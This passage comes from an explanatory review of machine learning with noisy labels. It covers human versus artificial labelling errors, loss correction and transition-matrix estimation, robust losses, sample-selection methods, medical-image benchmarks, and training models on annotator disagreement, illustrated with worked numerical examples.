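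| Training labels | Correct labels (%) | Accuracy with human errors (%) | Accuracy with artificial errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 91.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| One worker per image (average of three sets) | 82.3 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 59.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 |

When one worker labeled each image, human errors lowered the network's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, while artificial errors lowered it by only 1.9. The last row is less realistic because the researchers chose wrong labels whenever they could.

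Human labeling errors, unlike random ones, are concentrated in certain kinds of images. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each class into five groups of similar pictures and found that error rates varied between groups far more than chance would explain. People tend to mislabel images that look like another class, and they often make the same mistake on similar images. A network can then learn the mistake as if it were a real pattern.

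Suppose one truck in ten is photographed from an angle that makes it look like a car, and annotators label 80 percent of these trucks as cars. They label all other trucks correctly, so 8 percent of truck labels are wrong. The ideal model trained on these labels classifies every truck photographed from that angle as a car, so it gets 10 percent of trucks wrong, more than the annotators did. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all trucks, the ideal model would still classify every truck correctly.

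The gap varies in size. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found that human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones, although 40.2 percent of the labels differed from the official ones. Some of those differences weren't really errors. For instance, a picture of a man holding a flatfish had the official label "flatfish", but people tended to choose "man". For text, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a study in which BERT withstood artificial noise but did much worse with realistic, instance-dependent noise.

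Collecting human errors is expensive, so researchers also try to imitate them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, June 2026) presents a benchmark with 90 settings based on photographs, handwritten digits and census records. The researchers distorted each item, for example with blur or fog, and had several models label the distorted version. For each item, they used one randomly chosen model's label for training. An older benchmark instead used unreliable models to label undistorted images.

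At noise rates of about 10 to 20 percent, networks trained on the two benchmarks did about equally well. At 47 to 49 percent, standard training reached 63.3 percent accuracy on the older benchmark and 59.1 to 60.6 percent in two settings of the new one. The gap was much wider for Co-Teaching, which tries to avoid wrong labels by keeping the examples a network fits most easily. It scored 65.8 percent on the older benchmark and 42.8 to 44.9 percent on the new one.

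The wrong labels in the new benchmark were often consistent, which made them easy to fit. In one of the two settings, heavy speckling made the models mistake many different objects for frogs. The share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24 percent of those images showed frogs. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore be very different to learn from.

Human labels may not cause failures this severe. The benchmark's labels came from models, and the failures appeared only with strong distortions. When Islam and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, the settings with mild distortions were the closest match. The benchmark demonstrates the possible effects of consistent errors but doesn't measure how common such errors are in human labels.

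### When a model can beat its annotators

Models can be more accurate than the labels they learn from. *Who Said What* (2017) replaced half of the labels in MNIST with random wrong digits. A network trained on the result misclassified 2.29 percent of test images, compared with 1.01 percent after training on correct labels. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, the error rate was 8.23 percent.

The network in effect predicts the most common label among similar images. Suppose each image has one label, with a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Among 1,000 similar images of a seven, about 700 will be labeled "7", so a network that must treat them alike will classify them all as sevens. Projects usually pay several annotators per item so that the majority label corrects individual errors, but a model can get the same benefit from single labels if enough items are similar.

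The network also has to stop learning before it memorises the errors, or memorise them without losing the general pattern. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), a model trained on another model's labels fitted the more accurate ones first. Midway through training, its predictions were more accurate than some of the labels it was trained on.

CIFAR-10N shows how much the kind of error matters. With artificial errors, the network was more accurate than its training labels in every row of the table. With human errors, it was about 3 points more accurate than the single-worker labels but 3 points less accurate than the majority-vote labels. Voting had removed many of the individual workers' mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining errors were probably mistakes that several people had made on the same image. The network also had little room to improve on the majority-vote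 labels, which were 91 percent correct, because it reached only 92.9 percent accuracy even when trained on correct labels.

A vote among similar items cannot correct a mistake that most annotators make on all of them, such as taking the friendly dialect greeting for an insult. No training method can discover such a mistake from the labels alone. Suppose 70 percent of the greetings are labeled "toxic". All of them may be harmless, with annotators misreading 70 percent, or 70 percent may really be insults, with annotators making no mistakes. Both explanations predict the same labels. A project could choose between them by assuming that annotators misread all harmless comments equally often. But annotators rarely mistake ordinary harmless comments for insults, so the project would conclude that most of the greetings are insults even if all of them were harmless. Feng and colleagues note that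 instance-dependent noise generally cannot be identified without strong assumptions.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the labels. A language model's pretraining data may include enough of the dialect for the model to recognise the greeting, but fine-tuning it on many of these labels would teach it the annotators' mistake.

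## Training methods that correct for label errors

Every training method that corrects for label errors relies on an assumption about how the errors arise. The assumption might be that the annotators' error rates are known, for example, or that a network learns wrong labels last. If the assumption is false, the method can do worse than ordinary training.

### Correcting the loss

In the earlier retinal example, 60 percent of the spots are microaneurysms, but annotators record 30 percent of those as dust. Only 42 percent of the spots are therefore labeled "microaneurysm", so ordinary training leads to the wrong prediction. The noise transition matrix T has the row (0.7, 0.3) for microaneurysms and (0, 1) for dust.

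Forward correction inserts T between the model's output and the loss. The output p now stands for the probabilities of the true classes. Multiplying it by T gives the probabilities of the recorded labels, and the loss compares these with the label ỹ that annotators recorded:

L_forward = −log [Tᵀp]_ỹ = −log Σ_k T_kỹ p_k.

If the model gives "microaneurysm" a probability of q, the predicted share of "microaneurysm" labels is 0.7q. The loss is lowest when 0.7q = 0.42, so the ideal output is q = 0.6, the true share. After training, the project drops T and uses p.

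Backward correction changes the loss instead. Let ℓ be the vector of the model's losses for each possible label. The corrected loss is the entry of T⁻¹ℓ for the recorded label. In the example, a spot recorded as a microaneurysm has a corrected loss of 1.43ℓ_A − 0.43ℓ_B, where A is microaneurysm and B is dust, and a spot recorded as dust has a corrected loss of ℓ_B. Annotators record true microaneurysms as microaneurysms 70 percent of the time and as dust 30 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss for these spots is ℓ_A, the same as if the annotators had made no mistakes.

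As the model becomes certain that a spot recorded as a microaneurysm is one, ℓ_B grows without limit. Because ℓ_B has a negative weight, the corrected loss then falls without limit, and training keeps pushing the model to be more confident. Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis for this reason.

Both versions need the right T, and in practice most projects assume that one T applies to every item in a class.

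### Estimating the noise transition matrix

The most direct way to estimate T is to have experts relabel a sample and count how often annotators recorded each true class as each label. The estimate is rough if the sample is small. With 50 true microaneurysms, an estimated error rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a rare class might have only a few examples.

Anchor points can be used to estimate T without trusted labels. An anchor point is an item that certainly belongs to one class, so the probabilities of its recorded labels are exactly that class's row of T. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train a model on the recorded labels, find the item with the highest predicted probability for each class,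 and copy the model's probabilities for that item into that class's row of T.

A whole row then depends on the model's output for one item, and the search tends to pick items on which the model is overconfident. More data may help very little. In the worst case, with 16 features and moderately smooth class probabilities, the error shrinks as n^(−1/18), where n is the number of examples. Halving the error would then take about 262,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average.

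De Juan and colleagues therefore average over many items. For each class, they train a classifier on half the data to separate items with that label from the rest. They rank the other half by the classifier's score and keep only the top items, choosing the cut-off that gives the largest share with that label while keeping a minimum number of items. The labels of the kept items give the row of T for that class. If 80 percent of the items kept for the digit seven have the label "7" and 15 percent have the label "1", those percentages are the estimated probabilities that a seven gets each label. The classifier only has to rank items well, but the estimate is still biased if few items clearly belong to the class. A second version trains classifiers with different penalties for leaving an item out.

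They tested both versions on a dataset of 26 letters after randomly changing 20 percent of the labels. With random forests as the classifiers, the average error per entry of T was 0.044 for anchor points and 0.005 to 0.006 for the new versions. Anchor points therefore did worse than assuming no label errors, which would have given an average error of about 0.015. With logistic regression, a weaker classifier, all three estimates were worse than assuming no label errors. In a harder test, where 45 percent of each class's labels were moved to one other class, anchor points had the smallest error in two of seven comparisons. The noise was always artificial and depended only on the class. The tests measured the error in T, not the accuracy of models trained with it.

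A project with several labels per item can also estimate T from how often its annotators agree. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper from Amazon and Sapienza University of Rome, start from the table M, where M_ij is the probability that one annotator chooses i and another chooses j. They assume that all annotators have the same symmetric T, that each is right more than half the time on every class, and that their errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Then

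M = T D T,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the class shares, which the project must know. If all classes are equally common, T is the matrix square root of D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2). The solution also works when class sizes differ, as long as annotators never confuse classes of different sizes. These assumptions are how the method gets around the problem that two annotators' labels cannot normally determine their error rates.

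Even a published kappa is enough if the errors are spread evenly over C equally common categories. Each annotator's error rate is then

(1 − 1/C)(1 − √κ).

A kappa of 0.64 implies an error rate of 10 percent with two categories and 18 percent with ten. But the formula treats all agreement beyond chance as accuracy, so it gives an error rate of zero for annotators who always make the same mistakes.

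Bucarelli and colleagues used their estimated T to calculate the probability that each class was the true one, as Dawid and Skene's method does, and trained models on these soft labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10N was 74.1 percent, compared with 73.6 for majority-vote labels and 73.9 for Dawid-Skene labels. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. On English tweets by politicians, the gain over majority voting was 0.7 points, or less than half a tweet in a test set of about 50. The gain was larger on photographs of rubbish with artificial label errors (73.6 against 68.2 percent), even though the matrix used to generate those errors was not symmetric.

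### Why forward correction fails with the exact matrix

Many researchers blamed forward correction's disappointing results on poor estimates of T. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the method the exact matrix. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors for 800 passes through the data, without the extra techniques that often accompany such methods. Test accuracy at first rose above that of uncorrected training, but then fell, and by the end the correction made no difference.

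The method's guarantee concerns unlimited data, but a network trains on a finite set that it can memorise. The retinal spots show how this undoes the correction. Forward correction pushes the model's probability for each class k towards

q_k = T_kỹ p_k / Σ_j T_jỹ p_j,

which is the probability of class k given the recorded label and the model's current output. Suppose the output for "microaneurysm" is 0.6. For a spot recorded as dust, the target is 0.18/0.58, or 0.31, whereas ordinary training would have a target of zero. For a spot recorded as a microaneurysm, the target is 1. Averaged over all the spots, the targets come to 0.6, so the output stays where it should.

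Forward correction slows memorisation but doesn't stop it, because that balance holds only while the network treats the spots alike. Once the network can recognise a particular spot recorded as dust, no other label offsets that spot's own. The output moves from 0.6 towards 0.31, which lowers the target to 0.12, and the two keep falling until the output is close to zero.

For a single memorised example, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the class with the largest T_kỹ. Under symmetric noise, this class is the recorded label, so the corrected network memorises the same errors as an uncorrected one. With other matrices, it can be a different class. In a hypothetical example from Feng and colleagues, annotators record 45 percent of birds as dogs but label only 40 percent of dogs correctly. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts "bird" for every animal recorded as a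 dog. In practice, training may get stuck at the recorded label before reaching that minimum.

The proof assumes one label for every possible input, so it applies better to memorised images than to new ones. But the same collapse occurred in the experiment, which used new images. This is good evidence that a better estimate of T would not be enough.

Feng and colleagues then tried to limit memorisation by combining forward correction with pretraining and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four rates of symmetric noise. DivideMix is a selection method.

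| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 87.1 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| Correction, mixup, frozen pretrained network | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 |
| Correction, mixup, fully trained pretrained network | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 |

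They call the combined methods "fully competitive" with selection, but DivideMix did better at every noise rate except 90 percent. Clothing1M is a set of a million shopping photographs, about 38.5 percent of them mislabeled. On it, DivideMix reached 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 72.2 percent for the better combination and 69.0 percent for ordinary training.

The table also does not show how much the correction contributed, since it has no row for pretraining and mixup without it. At 20 percent noise, mixup alone did as well as the best combination. A separate test compared corrected and uncorrected training on top of a frozen pretrained network. The correction raised accuracy mainly at high noise rates but improved calibration more consistently. Symmetric noise would be expected to produce this pattern, because it distorts probabilities more than it changes the most likely class.

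### Losses that are less sensitive to outliers

Another approach needs no estimate of T. Cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, has no upper limit, so a label that the model considers very unlikely has a large effect on training. Mean absolute error (MAE) is limited to 2:

L_MAE = Σ_k |y_k − p_k| = 2(1 − p_y),

where y_k is 1 for the recorded label and 0 otherwise. The difference is clearest in how strongly each loss pushes up the model's score for the recorded label. The push is 1 − p_y for cross-entropy and 2p_y(1 − p_y) for MAE. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01, that is 0.99 against 0.02, so MAE almost ignores the label.

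MAE can withstand symmetric noise because its losses for all K possible labels always add up to 2(K − 1). The average loss on an item of true class y is therefore

2ε + [1 − εK/(K − 1)] L_MAE(y),

where ε is the noise rate. While the bracket is positive, the model that minimises the average loss on noisy labels also minimises it on correct ones. The project doesn't have to know ε, but it does have to assume that the noise is symmetric.

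The drawback is slow learning. With 100 classes, an untrained model gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so MAE almost ignores the correct labels too. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018 called generalised cross-entropy:

L_q = (1 − p_y^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

This loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero, and it equals half of MAE at q = 1. With q = 0.7, when the model assigns the given label a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to that label's logit has a magnitude of about 0.04.

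These losses also exaggerate majorities. Suppose 70 percent of the labels for one kind of comment are "toxic". The output that minimises the expected loss is 0.7 with cross-entropy, 0.94 with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, and 1 with MAE. This exaggeration may be useful if the other 30 percent of labels are mistakes, but not if they are sincere judgements.

### Selecting examples with a low loss

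Because networks usually fit correct labels first, a wrong label tends to have a high loss early in training. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, uses this to choose examples. It trains two networks at once and repeats three steps for each small batch:

1. Calculate each network's loss on every example.
2. For each network, select the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Update each network on the examples selected by the other.

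The share of examples the method keeps starts at 100 percent and falls to 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate, so users have to know or guess that rate. The networks start from different random weights and make partly different mistakes. A single network trained on its own selection would be more likely to reinforce its errors.

DivideMix does not need the noise rate. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses, one for a low-loss group and one for a high-loss group. The probability that example i, with loss ℓ_i, belongs to the low-loss group is

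w_i = π₁N₁(ℓ_i) / [π₁N₁(ℓ_i) + π₂N₂(ℓ_i)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the sizes of the groups and N₁ and N₂ are their curves. Examples with a high w_i keep their labels. For the others, DivideMix discards the label but keeps the image, and trains on the networks' own predictions in place of the label. According to Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels*, methods of this kind have achieved the best results on image benchmarks. They also cite evidence that such methods do worse than matrix-based ones when the features of the image cause the label.

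A high loss shows only that a label is unusual for that kind of item. If 70 percent of annotators mistake the dialect greeting for an insult, a model that has learned this pattern assigns a loss of 0.36 to the wrong label and 1.20 to the correct one. Co-teaching with an assumed noise rate of 30 percent would then tend to discard the correct labels. For a comment like "You're being ridiculous", where annotators differ only in their standards, it would remove the minority's judgements and train the model on a false consensus.

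### Finding likely errors to relabel

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, produces a list of suspect labels for people to check or for a project to delete. It first divides the data into parts and trains a model on all but one part at a time, so that each item gets a prediction from a model that did not train on its label. For each class j, it calculates a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j among items recorded as j. It then counts

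C_ij = the number of items recorded as i whose predicted probability of j is at least t_j.

An item that passes the thresholds for several classes counts only towards the most probable of them. Items for which i and j differ are the likely errors. Once rescaled to match the number of items with each recorded label, the table also gives an estimate of T.

The thresholds account for the model being less sure about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 for "toxic" and 0.9 for "not toxic". The method will flag a comment labeled "not toxic" if the model gives it a 0.7 probability of being toxic, but it won't flag a comment labeled "toxic" if the model gives it a 0.8 probability of being not toxic.

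Confident learning assumes that error rates depend only on the class, and it works best when the model and the annotators make different mistakes. They make the same mistake on the dialect greeting. The model gives each greeting a 0.7 probability of being toxic, so the method flags the 30 percent of labels that are right and none of the wrong ones. A reviewer who speaks the dialect would reject every flag but never see the wrong labels.

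### A benchmark of medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. They added artificial errors to four of the datasets. To create instance-dependent noise, they trained a model on correctly labelled images and drew wrong labels from its predictions, so a wrong label usually named a class that the image resembled. The other three datasets had real errors. In DRTiD, for example, community health workers had graded the retinal photographs used for training, and an expert consensus supplied the test labels.

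The table shows accuracy averaged over the last five passes through the data. PathMNIST contains tissue slides in roughly balanced classes, and DermaMNIST contains skin lesions in very unequal classes. VolMinNet estimates T without anchor points. SCE adds a term proportional to MAE to cross-entropy, and CDR limits how much training can change the network weights that seem to be fitting noise. DISC selects examples by the model's confidence and relabels some of the rest.

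| Method | PathMNIST, 50% noise | DermaMNIST, 20% noise | DermaMNIST, 50% noise | DRTiD, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5 | 80.0 | 55.4 | 46.4 |
| VolMinNet | 54.0 | 71.2 | 38.1 | 47.5 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 77.4 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 82.0 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 38.3 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 79.5 | 68.2 | 45.2 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 |

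Selection was far better than the alternatives on the balanced slides. It also did well at 50 percent noise on two other imbalanced datasets, one of blood cells and one of CT scans. Methods that estimate a single transition matrix T did poorly under instance-dependent noise, which they were not designed for. At 90 percent noise, every method failed.

The skin lesion results show that total accuracy can be misleading. Common moles make up about 67 percent of the images, so a model that labelled every image a common mole would be about as accurate as DivideMix. At 20 percent noise, Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled examples of two minority classes early in training, and its accuracy on both classes was zero. Those examples had higher losses than most mislabelled ones because the network had seen too few of them to learn to recognise the two classes.

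To check that imbalance was responsible, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20 percent noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat ordinary training on every class of the balanced version. On the imbalanced version, they still had higher total accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the minority classes. CDR beat ordinary training on every class of both versions.

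On the datasets with real errors, SCE and CDR were the most reliable, although their gains were often small. On Kaggle DR+, another collection of retinal photographs, they reached 65.9 and 67.9 percent, compared with 65.6 for ordinary training and 54.0 for DivideMix. Ma and colleagues then modified DISC, partly by giving each class its own selection threshold. Its accuracy on DRTiD rose from 45.2 to 57.2 percent.

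### Trusted labels or a better algorithm?

Stopping training earlier improved accuracy on DRTiD more than most of the methods designed for label noise. Ordinary training ended at 46.4 percent accuracy. Ma and colleagues got 59.4 percent by instead using the model from the point in training where it scored best on a validation set with noisy labels. None of the ten original methods did as well when the stopping point was chosen the same way. The best possible stopping point would have given 61.5 percent.

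Noisy validation labels can work well under symmetric noise because a model's accuracy on them rises linearly with its true accuracy. Consistent human errors break this relationship, since a model can also score better by reproducing them. Co-teaching and VolMinNet scored 11 to 12 points below their best when noisy validation labels were used to choose the stopping point. Trusted validation labels might have prevented much of that loss.

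Relabelling part of the training set is a less efficient use of the same effort. If 20 percent of 50,000 labels are wrong, relabelling a random 5,000 corrects about 1,000 errors and lowers the noise rate only to 18 percent. If a method like confident learning chooses the 5,000 and half of its flags are right, the rate falls to 15 percent. The same 5,000 labels can improve what the model learns from all the others if they are used to choose a stopping point or to estimate T.

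Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, use 45,000 images with noisy labels and 5,000 with trusted labels, or as few as 1,000 trusted images in a harder test. The trusted images have no noisy labels, so a part of the network trained on the noisy data predicts the labels annotators would have given them. A small second network learns to convert that prediction and the image's features into the trusted label, then corrects the rest of the data. The main model trains on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats. To keep a bad round from spoiling the labels, the method takes a weighted average of the original labels and every round of corrections, with the weights that work best on held-out trusted images. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible weights never make the labels worse on average, but users have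 to estimate those weights from a small sample.

Sun and colleagues also use a small trusted set. They train a network on it to adjust the main model's outputs for each example during training. Lin and colleagues point out that such methods need much more memory and computation, because every update to the main model involves a trial update to test the adjustment.

A method that fails with one label per item can also work well with several. Feng and colleagues compared forward correction using the exact T with an ideal selection method that knew which labels were correct. As they increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, forward correction's accuracy approached that of ideal selection, and its calibration was much better. This is probably because a network can no longer fit an image's labels perfectly by memorising one of them. Both methods used information that no real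 project has, so the experiment does not show how much extra labels would help in practice.

None of these studies compares spending the same budget on relabelling and on a better algorithm, so they don't show which is worth more. The cheapest options are worth trying first. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a combination of standard techniques, such as data augmentation and averaging a model's weights over training, beat the best specialised methods. A project could start with those techniques and a few hundred trusted validation labels that include enough examples of each rare class, then check whether a specialised method improves on the result.

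## Training models on disagreement itself

Most corrections for label noise treat an unusual label as a probable mistake, so they can discard sincere judgements when annotators' standards differ. Some researchers therefore train models to predict how a group would split over a comment, or which label each person would give it. Supporters of this approach call it perspectivism.

### The case against a single label

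*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early and combative argument that annotator disagreement carries information. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, which are used in medical scans, showed signs of a particular disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell from the sentence which was meant. Aroyo and Welty base their argument on the finding that annotators disagreed a lot about vague sentences and not at all about a clear one. Stricter guidelines would raise agreement only by forcing people into choices they don't believe in.

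Aroyo and Welty also call truth "entirely relative" except in mathematics, and tie it to what people agree on. Their own examples don't fit this. One sentence about haemophilia and a joint disease said only that a doctor had identified a relationship, but medical experts marked the relation as causal because they knew that one causes the other. Aroyo and Welty count this against the experts, which makes sense only if there is a right answer about what the sentence says. They also class as low quality any worker who keeps disagreeing with the crowd and with every other individual.

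In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) makes the more modest claim that a single label makes sense for a question like whether a picture contains a bird, but often doesn't for language. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that two labels cannot both be right, and treats errors such as attention slips separately. Plank cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of their natural language inference data. That is too much to ignore, but it is compatible with most items having one best answer.

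Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two ways for a project to handle annotator disagreement, weak and strong perspectivism. A project following the weak version collects several opinions but may still reduce them to one label, while one following the strong version keeps all the labels through training and testing.

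Cabitza and colleagues support their case with a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority on more than 89 percent of them. They conclude that the majority label represented hardly anybody well. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same level of agreement. If each radiologist independently got 12 percent of the images wrong, the majority would almost always be right, and each radiologist would match it on about 88 percent.

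### One comment, three models

Suppose ten annotators read a joke about a religious leader and six call it toxic. A majority vote would label the joke toxic and leave the other four judgments out of the data.

The simplest alternative to training on the majority label is to train on the soft label, with p = 0.6 for "toxic". Cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model's output q is also 0.6. Each training step pushes the model's raw score for "toxic" down by an amount proportional to q − p. If q is 0.9, the soft label pushes the score down with a strength of 0.3, while the majority label pushes it up with a strength of 0.1. Including the comment ten times, with six copies labelled "toxic", can achieve the same effect without special code.

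A soft label does not record who disagreed. Suppose five of ten annotators are religious and all five call a joke toxic, while only one of the other five does. The joke's soft label is 60% toxic. A comment that all ten annotators found borderline could have the same label, and a model trained on soft labels would treat the two alike.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept this information by giving each annotator a separate output. BERT turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, which all the outputs share, and a small extra layer for each annotator converts the list into that person's predicted label. The loss for text i is

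L_i = −Σ_j log p_j(y_ij | x_i),

where j runs over the annotators who labelled the text, and p_j(y_ij | x_i) is the probability that annotator j's output gives to the label y_ij that this person chose. For the joke, six outputs learn to say "toxic" and four learn to say "not toxic". A model that must give everyone the same prediction cannot get its average loss on the joke below 0.67. With separate outputs, each giving its annotator's actual label a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.11.

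Most texts train only a few of the outputs. The Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets that Davani and colleagues used, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 annotators, but only about three labels per post. At test time, all 18 outputs vote, so a correct prediction can count as an error. Suppose the ten people who read the joke belong to a pool of 18, and six of the other eight would have called it harmless. The full pool would then judge the joke harmless by ten votes to eight, but a model that predicted all 18 votes correctly would be marked wrong because the recorded majority is "toxic".

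Even so, Davani and colleagues report that this approach matched or beat training on majority labels in one hate speech task and six emotion tasks. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so a website could use it to choose which comments a human moderator should read.

Giving each annotator a separate output becomes impractical with a large crowd. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 comments labelled by 17,280 people, most of whom had labelled only 20. A layer like the one in Davani and colleagues' model has more than 1,500 weights for each annotator, far too many to learn from 20 labels. The model in *Jury Learning* instead learns an embedding for each annotator, a list of 32 numbers that it combines with its representation of the text.

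A toy version with one number per person shows the idea. Let the probability that annotator j calls comment i toxic be

1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i + b_i e_j))),

where a_i is higher for comments that people in general find toxic, b_i measures how much the comment divides people along one dimension, and e_j is the annotator's position on that dimension. With a = 0 and b = 3 for the joke, the six annotators at e = 1 each have a 95 percent chance of calling it toxic and the four at e = −1 have a 5 percent chance, for an average of 59 percent. A comment with a = 0.4 and b = 0 gives everybody a 60 percent chance. The averages are almost the same, but only the joke divides the annotators into camps. Because all annotators share the a and b values, someone's 20 labels have to determine only that person's e.

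Grouping annotators is a compromise between training one model for everyone and one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. It reports that this approach outperformed both majority-vote training and individual models, and needed fewer resources to train than the individual models did.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues used their embeddings to let a website's operators choose whose judgements count. The operators specify a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment from 0 to 4, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many random juries of the same composition and reports the median of the averages. The model has embeddings for demographic groups as well as individuals, but it predicts each juror's rating separately,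 so predictions for members of the same group can differ.

Changing a jury's composition can reverse its verdict. Suppose that, in a large pool of annotators, all the religious annotators and one in five of the others would call the joke toxic. If juries of twelve cast yes-or-no votes and six jurors are religious, about 74 percent of juries would have a "toxic" majority and the rest would tie. With three religious jurors, about 74 percent would have a "not toxic" majority.

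Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries representative of the dataset's annotators would have had, and they changed 14 percent of the classifications. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels.

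The standard model predicts the same score for every annotator on a given item, so any method that learns who is strict and who is lenient should beat it. Gordon and colleagues cite work in which adding a single number per annotator made predictions of individual labels far more accurate. Some of their gain may therefore come only from learning how lenient each annotator is. The 14 percent figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the changed decisions were better.

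### Scoring predicted disagreement

Accuracy against a majority label cannot show whether a model has learned a split, since any output above 0.5 is equally correct for the joke. Researchers score soft labels by their distance from the annotators' actual split. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences over all categories:

D = Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

If a model predicts 80 percent "toxic" for the joke, the distance is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4. Cross-entropy is harder to interpret, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on the joke but zero on a comment with a unanimous label.

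For graded labels, the Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the grades are. It multiplies the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other by how far it moves. If every annotator gives a reply a sarcasm grade of 1, a prediction with all its probability on grade 2 has a distance of 1, and a prediction with all its probability on grade 6 has a distance of 5. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

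Models that predict each annotator's label can be scored by the share of labels they get wrong or, for graded labels, by the average size of the error. A model can score badly on these measures even when its soft label is perfect. Suppose six of the ten annotators voted the joke "toxic". A model might also predict six "toxic" votes but assign four of them to annotators who disagreed. It would then be wrong about eight of the ten annotators, because it would also miss four of the real "toxic" votes.

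Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues compared many training methods on the same datasets in their survey, *Learning from Disagreement*, and found that the ranking of methods depended critically on the measure used to score them.

### How well can models predict a split?

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) provided early evidence from image recognition. The study fine-tuned several image networks on the human soft labels in CIFAR-10H and compared this with using ordinary labels, single labels sampled from the human ones, and one soft label shared by a whole category. The last comparison is the most useful because it tests whether disagreement about a particular picture adds anything to knowing that people sometimes confuse cats with dogs. Cabitza and colleagues cite the work as evidence that human uncertainty can improve performance and generalisation.

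That result does not extend to every dataset. Uma and colleagues found that soft labels alone beat aggregated labels when each item had many labels from high-quality annotators. Otherwise, training on soft and single labels together generally predicted the single label best.

More recent evidence comes from a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues organised around four datasets (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table shows errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. For graded labels, the error is the average miss as a fraction of the scale's range. For irony, it is the share of wrong labels, and for natural language inference, it is a similar measure that allows several labels per item.

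| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, graded 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, graded −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

For irony, the best system mispredicted about 29 percent of individual labels, compared with 32 percent for a rule that ignores both the text and the annotator. No other team did significantly better than the rule.

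Systems did far better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled everything. The best paraphrase predictions were off by 0.8 points on the 11-grade scale, compared with 3.6 for the simple rule. But these annotators had also explained their labels, and the top systems used the explanations. An explanation often reveals the label, so predicting an item's label is easier with its explanation than from new text alone.

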